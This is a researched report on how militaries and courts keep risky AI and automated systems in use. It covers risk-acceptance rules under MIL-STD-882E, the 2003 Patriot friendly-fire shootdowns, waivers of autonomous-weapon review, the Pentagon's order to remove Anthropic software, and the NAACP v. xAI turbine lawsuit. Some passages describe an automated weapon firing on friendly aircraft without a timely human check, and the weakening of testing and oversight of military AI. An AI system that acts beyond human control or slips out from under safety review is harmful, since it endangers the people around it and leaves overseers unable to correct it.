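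Other systems stayed in use with incomplete safeguards. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact system had proper guardrails, but its own list showed an incomplete independent review and an unfinished monitoring plan. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact system had not met all the requirements either. The Department of Homeland Security had not published an updated list, so outsiders could not check whether it had applied the practices to Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to identify people by their faces.

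Neither NASA nor the Environmental Protection Agency appears to have disclosed a waiver for these gaps. Under the memorandum, an agency in this position should obtain a waiver or stop using the system. The budget office can demand an explanation, but it does not appear to have publicly ordered any agency to switch a system off. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so someone whom Mobile Fortify had misidentified could not rely on it in court.

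## How armed forces accept known risks and exempt systems they need

The American rules for high-impact AI do not cover weapons, military command or intelligence systems. The armed forces rely instead on risk acceptance, in which an official, usually from the organisation that wants the system, signs off on a known hazard and the system stays in use.

### How the Pentagon ranks a hazard

Under the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, engineers identify each hazard, then judge how severe the resulting accident could be and how likely it is. The categories below come from the 2012 text, although AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* lists a version dated September 2023.

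An accident is "catastrophic" if it could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, do significant, irreversible damage to the environment, or cost at least $10 million. "Critical" accidents include those that could put three or more people in hospital or cost between $1 million and $10 million. "Marginal" ones could make someone miss a day's work or cause losses of at least $100,000, and anything smaller is "negligible".

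| Probability over one item's life | Example figure | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | At least 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
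| Improbable | Below 1 in 1 million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The figures are the standard's own examples, and a programme can use others if it documents them.

The level of a risk determines who can accept it. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), a program manager can accept low and medium risks. A program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, accepts serious risks, and the component acquisition executive, the most senior purchasing official in a service such as the Army, accepts high risks. For serious and high risks, a representative of the system's future users must also formally agree.

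A single death counts as catastrophic in the risk matrix, so an accident that could kill one soldier falls in the same column as one that could kill a thousand people. A programme can add finer categories with approval, but without them the matrix is of little use for assessing the very large accidents that worry people most about advanced AI.

### From "occasional" to "remote"

Suppose an army plans to buy 1,000 self-driving supply trucks. Tests show that the software sometimes fails to recognise a soldier lying on the ground. The worst result is death, so the severity is "catastrophic". The engineers estimate that each truck has a 1 in 500 chance of killing someone this way during its life, which makes the probability "occasional" and the risk "high". The Army's acquisition executive would have to accept that risk, knowing that the fleet would probably kill about two people.

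The engineers then revise the estimate to 1 in 2,000. The probability is now "remote" and the risk is "serious", so a program executive officer can accept it. The expected number of deaths has fallen from two to a half. If a later estimate were below one in a million, the risk would be "medium", and the program manager could accept it without the users' formal agreement.

The new figure may be justified if, for example, the manufacturer added a heat-sensing camera that detects people on the ground and tests confirmed that it works. But the engineers could also reach 1 in 2,000 without changing the truck, by assuming that soldiers lie in the road a quarter as often as they first thought. A program manager who is behind schedule has a reason to welcome that assumption, because a more senior official might otherwise ask harder questions or refuse to accept the risk.

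A small change in estimated risk can change the signature required if it crosses a category boundary. At 1 in 900, the fleet would be expected to kill 1.1 people, and at 1 in 1,100, 0.9 people. These rates require different signatures, even though no test an army could afford would distinguish them. Much larger differences within a category don't affect the signature required. "Remote" covers everything from one expected death in the fleet to a 1 in 1,000 chance of any death.

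The standard limits how a programme can lower its risk estimates. Engineers should remove a hazard by redesign if they can, and otherwise add safety devices, then warnings. Procedures and training come last, and the standard advises against relying on them alone when an accident could be catastrophic or critical. Engineers must also verify that each measure works.

### Why AI software does not fit the matrix

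Engineers can estimate how likely a truck's brakes are to fail from data on thousands of similar brakes. The standard acknowledges that this does not work for software, where estimating the failure probability of a single function is "difficult at best" and past data from other programs do not help.

Testing can help, but only to a limited extent. Suppose each truck meets a soldier on the ground 200 times in its life. To keep the lifetime chance of a death below 1 in 1,000, the software can fail in no more than about one encounter in 200,000. By the arithmetic used earlier for AI models, the army would need about 600,000 independent encounters without a failure to show this with 95% confidence. Simulations could supply that many, but the result would depend on how closely they resembled real roads, weather and soldiers.

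An enemy can also change the probability. If opposing troops learn that the trucks ignore people on the ground, they can exploit the fault, and the failure rate measured on a test range becomes a poor guide to the rate in combat. Because the trucks all run the same software, one trick may work on all of them, whereas worn brakes rarely fail across a fleet on the same day.

MIL-STD-882E therefore uses a second method for software, based on how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has. The supply truck drives itself and nobody would have time to step in, so its software falls in the most demanding class. Engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. If they skip any of this work, they must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The program manager must then pay for the missing work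 or ask for formal acceptance of a high risk.

Treating missing evidence as high risk is a sensible default, but the required work suits ordinary programs better than modern AI. An engineer can read a conventional program line by line and find the instruction that causes a fault. A neural network's behaviour comes mostly from its learned weights, so an engineer could read all the code and still not know why the truck overlooks people on the ground.

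The method also requires less work if a person has to complete the software's command and independent backups exist. For the truck, the engineers would no longer have to analyse the code. Requiring less work makes sense if the person has time to think and enough information to disagree, but not if the person has learned to approve whatever the computer recommends.

### Patriot in 2003

The US Army's Patriot air defence system long predates modern AI, but it shows how an armed force handles an automated weapon that has killed people on its own side. Patriot's computers classify objects on radar and can fire on them automatically.

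On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The computer had classified the aircraft as a missile aimed at the battery's radar, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British inquiry blamed a combination of overly broad criteria for recognising such missiles, a friendly identification signal on the aircraft that probably was not working, and the battery crew's limited training and poor links to the wider air defence network.

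The Army kept Patriot in use. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that crews began keeping their launchers on standby, so a battery could not fire until someone made them ready. On 2 April a false missile track appeared on a battery's screen. A commander ordered the launchers made ready, and the system, still in automatic mode, fired. It destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

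The case for keeping Patriot was strong. It engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the war, and the coalition had no ready substitute, so withdrawing it would have been very disruptive. Changing the procedure was quick and inexpensive, but procedural changes belong to the weakest class of remedy in the current standard. The second shootdown shows why, because the new procedure depended on one person understanding, within seconds, what the system would do once its launchers were ready. The change may still have prevented other accidents.

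The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot crews had learned to trust the software, and it recommended giving operators more control. It also pointed out that about 60 Patriot units and 41,000 coalition flights had created millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. A failure rate that looked negligible in testing could still cause several deaths in a few weeks.

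### Senior review of autonomous weapons

The Pentagon requires extra review of some weapons that choose their own targets. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon subject to this review before formal development. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, and the vice chairman must then approve it before it reaches the troops.

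At the second review, the officials check that:

- commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force
- tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including possible enemy countermeasures
- engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour
- somebody is monitoring for changes that could cause failures
- lawyers have reviewed it

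A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings can require a new review. This suits AI systems because an update can change their behaviour.

The directive calls for officials to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, and makes clear that this does not mean never firing. It gives no number for an acceptable level.

Many systems are exempt from the senior review, including weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected and supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. Patriot would probably qualify for the second exemption when it defends a base. An article in War on the Rocks defends this exemption, arguing that such weapons have existed for decades and that existing reviews keep them safe enough. The 2003 deaths weaken that argument, but a senior review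 might also have missed the faults, because several were in training and communications.

The directive also excludes cyber tools and systems that are not weapons. A language model that summarises intelligence about possible targets may therefore avoid the review, even if officers rely on its summaries to choose what to bomb. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues for treating the whole chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This would close the gap, but it could bring a lot of ordinary office software into the review.

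### The waiver for urgent military need

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need" if one of the reviewing officials requests it. The directive does not define "urgent", limit how long a waiver lasts or require extra safeguards. The waiver covers only the senior review, so the department must still test the weapon, apply MIL-STD-882E and check that the weapon is lawful.

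Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a significant loophole. Nobody outside the government can say how often officials have used it. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Either no weapon had met the conditions for a review in the directive's first seven years, or officials had waived the review for every weapon that did. Four years later the Pentagon declined to discuss any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon was little more open by June 2026.

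Congress has since made it harder to use waivers in secret. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any waiver, describe the weapon, give the reason and state how long the waiver should last. The notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. Congress can ask questions or cut funding afterwards, but the waiver doesn't need its approval. No such notice appears to be public.

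The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it annually thereafter. The deadline was 3 September, but as of December the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. Annual reviews could help officials keep the rules current as AI changes, but could also give them more opportunities to loosen the rules.

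A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to warn against a rushed revision. Gallego (2026) argued that weaker tests could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that adversaries might trigger such incidents to get host countries to expel American forces. A safety failure could therefore also lead to a loss of military access, which is the kind of harm that commanders hope to avoid by fielding weapons quickly.

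The military's guidance on choosing targets also reflects the pressure to move quickly. A revision approved in April 2026 suggests that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revision also recognises serious moral and legal problems with relying on AI alone. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

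### Faster waivers and fewer testers

Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy went further than the directive's waiver. It created a "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive the Pentagon's internal requirements, but not those set by Congress. It also treated testing and certification rules as possible obstacles. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that an AI system may not do what its users intend.

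Hegseth may be right about some systems. A rule that delays a useful maintenance tool by a year can leave soldiers with unreliable aircraft. But the strategy applies his judgement to military AI in general, whereas MIL-STD-882E requires a separate judgement on each hazard. A board is also biased towards removing barriers when that is its purpose.

Directive 3000.09 is itself an internal rule, so the board might claim the power to waive it. If the board did so under the strategy, Pentagon lawyers could argue that this was not a waiver "under" the directive and that the Pentagon did not need to tell Congress. The argument looks weak, because the directive reserves such waivers for the deputy secretary, but it is unclear who could challenge it. The board does not appear to have published any decisions.

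Good waiver decisions depend on independent evidence. The Pentagon's main source is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created in 1983 to check whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Under Directive 3000.09, this office approves test plans for autonomous weapons in major programmes and judges whether those weapons have met the testing standards.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational testing office from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. No public evidence links the cut to a particular unsafe weapon. But the Pentagon was trying to adopt far more AI at the time, so each remaining tester probably has more to examine.

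Some testing of autonomous systems is moving closer to the people who want to use them. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth ordered preparations for a new command for autonomous warfare. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes one existing task force as responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would give a similar new command the authority to run operational tests. Troops who will use a weapon often notice problems that a distant test office would miss, but a task force that reports a serious fault may have to delay its own deployment.

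### Britain's approach

The Ministry of Defence published Britain's main rulebook for military AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. It applies the ministry's ethical principles, including human responsibility and reliability, throughout a system's life. Each major part of the ministry must have a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and projects with greater ethical risks need more senior approval.

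As with the American matrix, a lower rating can mean that someone less senior can sign for the risk. British practice differs more in requiring the people responsible for a system to keep reducing its risk until any further reduction would cost far more than it was worth. They also set out the evidence in a "safety case", a written argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use. The manager of the self-driving trucks would therefore have to explain why a heat-sensing camera was not worth buying, even if the risk was already rated medium.

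Britain also set up an independent military aviation regulator after a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review had found that the aircraft's safety case was badly flawed and that the Royal Air Force had let cost and operational demands distract it from safety. The regulator became part of a wider Defence Safety Authority in 2015. The authority is separate from the commands that operate the equipment, but it belongs to the same Ministry of Defence.

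When the British armed forces are exempt from civilian safety law, Ministry of Defence policy calls for results at least as good as the law would require, so far as reasonably practicable. The American waiver for autonomous weapons has no equivalent requirement. However, JSP 936, the ministry's policy on AI, is an internal document that the ministry can change, and there is little public evidence of how it has worked.

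### The order to remove Anthropic's software

In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered its forces to give up Anthropic's AI software, which they were using in a war. It had designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose military systems to sabotage or other interference. This security finding was contested and arose from a dispute over how the military could use Anthropic's Claude models. No public test or incident had shown that Claude was malfunctioning or that an enemy had tampered with it.

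In January Hegseth had ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Anthropic insisted that its models not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that existing rules already prohibited the uses that worried Anthropic. Talks failed in February, and the Pentagon formalized the designation on 5 March. Anthropic called it unlawful retaliation for its views, and courts have since disagreed about the government's actions.

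The Pentagon had a real concern about reliability. If a supplier can refuse certain uses, commanders may worry that it will withdraw its model during a crisis, although Anthropic denies that it would let them down. That concern is not evidence that the model itself is dangerous. The Pentagon could have addressed the concern by ending the contract or finding a second supplier, without declaring that Anthropic's products threatened its networks.

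In a memo of 6 March, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave units 180 days to remove all Anthropic products, starting with the most important systems, such as those for nuclear weapons and missile defence. Contractors also had to stop using the products on defence work. According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, Davies warned that adversaries could exploit vulnerabilities, with "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter".

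Yet the military was using Claude in the war with Iran at the time, mainly to sort and summarise large numbers of intelligence reports. Anthropic was then the only AI company with models running on the Pentagon's classified systems. OpenAI had signed an agreement and the Pentagon had arranged to use Grok, but neither could replace Claude immediately. The six-month period is understandable if Davies thought that removing Claude suddenly would harm operations, but it is harder to reconcile with a belief that catastrophe was likely at any moment.

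### Exemptions, moving deadlines and the NSA

Davies kept the sole power to grant exemptions. A unit had to submit a plan to reduce the risk and show that it needed the software for "mission-critical activities directly supporting national security operations where no viable alternative exists". *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) adds that exemptions were for "rare and extraordinary circumstances" and could continue after the deadline.

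This test is better than the one for autonomous weapons because its criteria include whether the unit has an alternative, and it requires a compensating measure. The official who decides also works outside the unit that wants the exemption. But the published details include no maximum length for an exemption and no duty to tell Congress or the public.

Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Alper that he expected "a flurry of waiver requests". A contractor may not know which of its applications rely on Claude.

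The removal deadline moved twice. Hegseth's announcement on 27 February implied a final date of 27 August, and the March memo moved it to 2 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that Davies issued a nearly identical memo on 2 April, which restarted the 180 days and set the deadline at 29 September. The new memo kept the removal order but left out the finding that had originally justified it, that Anthropic was "an unacceptable supply chain risk".

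The order also moved slowly down the chain of command. The Air Force issued its own instruction, less than a page long, on 21 May. Its research laboratory wrote to contractors on 9 July, asking them to report any Anthropic products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September.

Meanwhile, the National Security Agency, another part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's new model Mythos Preview, according to two sources cited in Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. Anthropic had limited access to about 40 organisations because of the model's hacking abilities. One source said that others in the department were using it too. The agency's purpose was unclear, but most organisations with access were looking for weaknesses in their own computers.

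The report does not prove that the agency broke the order, because the removal period had not ended and Davies may have granted an exemption. The agency would have had a good case for an exemption if no other model could find the same weaknesses. But starting to use a supplier's newest product is different from phasing out an old one. If the report is right, at least some officials thought Mythos's value to national security outweighed the claimed supply-chain risk.

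It is unknown how much Anthropic software the Pentagon had removed by December 2026. In July, the Air Force laboratory's contractors were still working out where they used it. The final deadline passed on 29 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published how many systems it cleared or how many exemptions Davies granted. The case shows that a military can order the removal of software it relies on, but provides no good evidence that the military can carry out such an order on time.

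NSPM-11, the June presidential memorandum, is meant to prevent a similar dispute. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects commanders from a supplier that changes its mind, but a developer that discovered a dangerous fault in its model could immediately withdraw only the civilian version. The military version would stay in use until officials agreed to act.

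### Who should judge the risk

The routes that keep a military system in use differ in who decides and who finds out:

| Route | Who decides | Reason required | Time limit | Who else must learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk acceptance under MIL-STD-882E | Program manager, program executive officer or acquisition executive | A documented assessment of the hazard | None, but officials must accept the risk again if it changes | Users' representative and later programme reviews, for serious and high risks |
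| Waiver of the review in Directive 3000.09 | Deputy secretary of defense | Urgent military need | None, but the notice must state the expected duration | Congress, within 30 days |
| Exemption from the Anthropic removal order | Chief information officer | A mission-critical use with no viable alternative | None reported | Nobody outside the Pentagon, as far as is known |
| Exception for a supplier that breaks NSPM-11's policies | Head of the agency | The relationship is necessary for national security | One year | Two presidential advisers, within 30 days |

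Only the waiver for autonomous weapons requires officials to notify anyone outside the executive branch.

There are good reasons to leave these decisions to the military. Suppose drones are attacking a remote base, and a new automatic gun would save two soldiers' lives a month on average. The gun also has a 5% monthly chance of shooting down a friendly helicopter with four people on board, which amounts to 0.2 expected deaths a month. The commander should use the gun. If a civilian regulator insisted on another six months of tests, the delay would prevent about one helicopter death but allow about twelve deaths from drone attacks. The commander also knows things that a regulator may not, such as how often helicopters fly near the base and whether the enemy is about to attack again.

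This conclusion depends on the 5% figure. If the true chance is 50%, the gun kills as many people as it saves, and the commander's unit is not the best judge of which figure is right. Its soldiers see the drones every day, while the helicopter accident has not happened yet, so their honest estimate of the risk may be too low. The balance can also change without anyone reviewing the decision. If the drone attacks stop, the gun still endangers helicopters but no longer saves anyone.

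The people at risk may also have no part in the decision. MIL-STD-882E gives the system's users a formal say in it, but the Tornado's crew were British airmen flying past an American Patriot battery, not users of the system. Civilians near a battlefield have even less influence.

The argument for battlefield discretion is mainly about who should make the final choice. An independent office could test the gun and report whether the probability of an accident is 5% or 50%, and the commander could still decide whether to use it. In an emergency, the gun may be needed before there is time to test it, but testers can begin work once it is in the field. Halving the Pentagon's independent test office makes this testing harder and leaves commanders with less reliable information for their decisions.

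## What courts do when a critical system is said to break the law

The armed forces usually keep decisions to accept a risk internal, but courts are outside the chain of command, and a judge can order a company, or even a navy, to stop doing something unlawful. In April 2026 the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, asked a federal court in Mississippi to shut down part of the power supply for Grok, an AI model the Pentagon had begun adopting in January. The case, *NAACP v. xAI*, concerns air pollution from a gas plant, not Grok's output. Because Grok needs electricity to run, an order against the plant could restrict this critical system as much as an order against the model itself.

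### A power plant on trailers

In July 2025 xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech bought land in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile from xAI's Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. It soon began installing house-sized gas turbines there. The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) counts 18 turbines by the end of August, 27 by December and 33 by mid-April. Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reports 69 by October.

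Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. An engineer working for the NAACP calculated that the 33 turbines could emit 2,508 tons a year. By October the figure was more than 5,000 tons, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), a statement from the NAACP's lawyers. The next-largest industrial source in the Memphis area emitted 743 tons in its latest reporting year. That is what the plant actually released, while the turbine figures are the most they could release, but the 33 turbines would have exceeded the plant's emissions at about 30% of their 2,508-ton maximum.

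The Clean Air Act requires the operator of a large new "stationary source" of pollution to get a permit before building it. The permit sets limits that reflect the best pollution controls available. xAI has no such permit for the 69 turbines, but in March 2026 it got one for a permanent plant of 41 turbines on the same site. By the company's modelling, that plant would emit almost 425 tons of nitrogen oxides a year from 1.2 gigawatts of capacity, or about 0.35 tons per megawatt. The first 27 temporary turbines could emit 3.5 tons per megawatt, ten times as much.

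In July 2025, four days after hearing of xAI's plans, Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that its temporary turbines needed no permit. The regulator called them "mobile" because each would stay on a flatbed trailer, and "temporary" because each would leave within 12 months. It still says they comply with state rules. The NAACP argues that the turbines are not mobile in the legal sense and that how long they stay is irrelevant.

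When the permanent turbines arrived late, the state let xAI run some of the temporary ones for five months past the 12-month limit. Most must stop by April 2027 and the last by 14 July, according to Mississippi Today's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*.

### The government's attempt to end the case

The NAACP sued xAI in a "citizen suit", which lets a private person or group enforce a public law against an alleged violator. Congress allowed these suits under the Clean Air Act in case federal and state officials failed to enforce it. The court can order the violator to comply and impose penalties, nearly all of which go to the US Treasury. The NAACP wants xAI to stop running the turbines until it has permits, and to pay $124,426 for each day of violation.

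On 15 June the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. Its filing, *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), quotes a declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security". Stanley said that Grok was one of only three advanced American models suitable for critical work on both secret and top-secret networks, and that its military version had features no other model offered. It had helped US forces fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours during the war with Iran. Stanley warned that limits on Grok's energy or spare computing capacity would severely affect many tools Pentagon staff use. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, added that a shutdown would immediately disrupt the state's economy.

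The Justice Department argued that the executive branch could end the case whatever its reasons, and that the court had no role in reviewing them. Under the Clean Air Act, the government may join a citizen suit at any time. A party that joins a case has the rights of an original party, and a plaintiff can normally drop a case before the defendant files an answer. The department concluded that the government could therefore join as a plaintiff and drop the whole case, even if the NAACP objected.

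The department also relied on the Constitution, which gives the president the power to execute federal law. It argued that seeking fines for the Treasury is part of that power, so a private group should not be able to seek them when the president objects. It asked the judge to interpret the Act in a way that avoided this conflict.

If courts accept this theory, a government decision not to enforce the law against a company would also protect it from private enforcement suits. At present, the company's neighbours can still sue when a regulator chooses not to act.

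The government can already block many citizen suits under the Clean Air Act by "diligently prosecuting" the violation itself. *Quick Takes*, from Harvard's Environmental & Energy Law Program, points out that the department barely explained how a rule about prosecuting a violation could let officials prevent anyone from prosecuting it. The department's comparison with the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue over fraud against the government, can also be used against it. Congress expressly gave the government power to dismiss those suits, which suggests that it would have written the same power into the Clean Air Act if it had wanted to.

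The NAACP said the department wanted xAI to be "allowed to break the law solely because the Trump administration says so", and that officials had never disputed that the pollution was unlawful. It also asked the judge to strike out the government's request to join. In July the government added the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to its motion, which *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) describes as correcting an apparent mistake. The EPA's position was awkward because in January it had rejected the idea that turbines like these were exempt as mobile sources, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*.

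### Where the case stands

On 19 October Judge Debra Brown ruled that the EPA's head could join the case but could not end it, finding no "fairly possible" reading of the Act that gave the government that power. She also wrote that the government's national security concerns were not relevant. The question was who could end the case, and the government itself had argued that the answer did not depend on its reasons. But military need becomes relevant when a judge decides whether to order the turbines switched off.

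In the latest major ruling, on 30 October, Brown rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the case. The company had argued that the turbines were mobile, that the NAACP had no right to sue and that citizen suits were unconstitutional. Brown disagreed on all three points, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. The judge reasoned that citizen suits are constitutional because citizens who sue in their own name over harm to themselves are not using the president's power.

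The ruling lets the case continue but does not establish that xAI broke the law. It still weakens the company's position because it removes the main reason Mississippi gave for not requiring permits.

The turbines can keep running in the meantime. In May the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop them while the case continues. The court scheduled a hearing for 24 August but postponed it, according to Webull, an investment platform. Brown had not ruled on the request when the October decision came out.

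The government has kept trying to stop the suit. On 23 October it filed a complaint asking Brown to declare that the suit cannot proceed over its objection, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026). By 30 November it was also seeking permission to appeal, according to Setty's *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (2026).

An appeal would go to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas, whose judges have already split on the question. In a 2024 case against ExxonMobil, eight of them warned that citizen suits could usurp the executive's role as prosecutor. Seven others saw no constitutional problem, partly because the government supported that suit, whereas it opposes this one. In November the developers of two data centres in San Antonio, Texas, also told a court that a citizen suit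 against them was unconstitutional, according to Mehta (2026), in *Data Center Cos. Challenge Constitutionality Of Citizen Suits*.

### Three Supreme Court cases on stopping unlawful activity

If Judge Brown finds that xAI probably broke the law, the court must still decide whether to stop the turbines. American courts do not automatically halt an illegal activity. The Supreme Court set the main rules for this decision in cases about a dam and two naval training programmes.

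*TVA v. Hill* (1978) is the strongest precedent for shutting something down regardless of the cost. In 1973, while the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, was building the Tellico Dam, a biologist discovered the snail darter, a three-inch fish, in the river the dam would flood. The Endangered Species Act required federal agencies to ensure that their projects did not threaten the survival of a listed species. When the case reached the Supreme Court, the dam was almost finished. Congress had spent more than $100 million on it and had kept funding it after learning about the fish. The Court stopped the dam by six votes to three. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had meant to prevent extinction "whatever the cost", so judges could not decide that the dam was worth more than the fish. Congress responded by creating a committee that could grant exemptions from the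 Act.

In *Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982), the Supreme Court let unlawful activity continue. Navy pilots training on the Puerto Rican island of Vieques sometimes missed their targets and dropped bombs into the sea, which legally counted as water pollution and required a permit the Navy didn't have. The trial judge found that the bombs were not harming the water and that stopping the training could seriously damage national defence, so he ordered the Navy to apply for a permit but let it keep training. The Supreme Court upheld the order by eight votes to one. It reasoned that Congress wanted clean water, and that a judge could pursue that goal without an immediate ban. In the Tellico case, by contrast, only stopping the dam could save the fish.

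*Winter v. NRDC* (2008) concerned Navy sonar training off southern California, which environmental groups said was injuring whales and dolphins. A lower court had let the training continue under several restrictions. The Navy challenged two of them, including a requirement to switch off the sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards, and the Supreme Court removed both.

The Court held that anyone seeking a preliminary injunction must show four things:

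- they are likely to win the case
- they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order
- the balance of hardships favours them
- the order is in the public interest

The Supreme Court said the lower courts were wrong to accept a "possibility" of irreparable harm as enough, but it rested its decision mainly on the last two points. Senior officers had sworn that the restrictions would make it harder to train crews to find enemy submarines, and the Court gave their judgement great weight. It did not decide whether the Navy had broken the law, and it said that military interests do not always win.

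### Would a judge switch off the turbines?

The NAACP argues, much as the Court reasoned in *TVA v. Hill*, that Congress has already weighed the costs by forbidding companies to build major sources of pollution without a permit. On this view, the money xAI has already spent should count for little, particularly because the company chose to build before getting a permit. But *Romero-Barcelo* also concerned a missing permit, and the Court let the judge decide whether to stop the activity. Brown will probably have the same choice.

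The biggest difference between the turbines and the bombs at Vieques is the harm. The trial judge in the Vieques case found no real damage to the water, whereas the turbines emit pollutants that can worsen asthma and heart disease. Some NAACP members lived less than a mile away, and one of them, a nurse named Khadijah Sheard, moved to escape the plant. xAI can reply that nobody has shown that the turbines made a particular person ill. The same is true of most air pollution, because it raises the risk for thousands of people and doctors can seldom trace one asthma attack to one source. If judges demanded that kind of proof, neighbours could hardly ever get an injunction in time.

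*Winter* is the government's strongest precedent. Stanley's declaration serves the same purpose as the Navy officers' testimony in that case, and Brown would probably accept that Grok is useful in war. But the officers described how specific restrictions would affect specific exercises. The passages the Justice Department quotes from Stanley concern Grok as a whole, and do not show how much of the military version's work depends on the Southaven turbines or whether xAI could run it somewhere else.

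The share of the turbines' electricity that the military version needs is probably the most important fact in the case. If it needs 5%, xAI could keep it running through a near-total shutdown of the turbines by cutting back its public chatbot or the training of new models. Military need would then justify keeping a few turbines, but not all 69. If the military version needs most of the electricity, the case would look much more like *Winter*.

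Brown should also want to know how quickly the Pentagon could switch to another model. By Stanley's own count, two others were suitable for secret and top-secret networks. But moving military software to a new model takes time, and those two may lack features that troops rely on.

Judge Brown could also order something narrower than a shutdown. In May, only the 14 smallest of the 33 turbines had proper controls for smog-forming pollution, so he could stop the dirtiest ones first or set a deadline for fitting controls. Based on the public facts, such an order looks easier to defend than a complete shutdown or no order.

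Delay favours xAI. The state's order requires all the temporary turbines to be gone by July 2027, so an injunction protects the neighbours less with each month that passes. The court could still impose penalties afterwards, which at $124,426 a day would come to about $45 million for a full year of violation. But penalties would not undo the pollution the neighbours had already breathed, and a company in a hurry to build the most powerful AI might consider $45 million a reasonable price for the electricity.

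### Anthropic's two lawsuits

The government is trying to keep a military AI supplier running in *NAACP v. xAI* and to keep one out in the litigation over Anthropic. The Pentagon based the supply-chain designation behind its removal order on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designation under each law in a different court.

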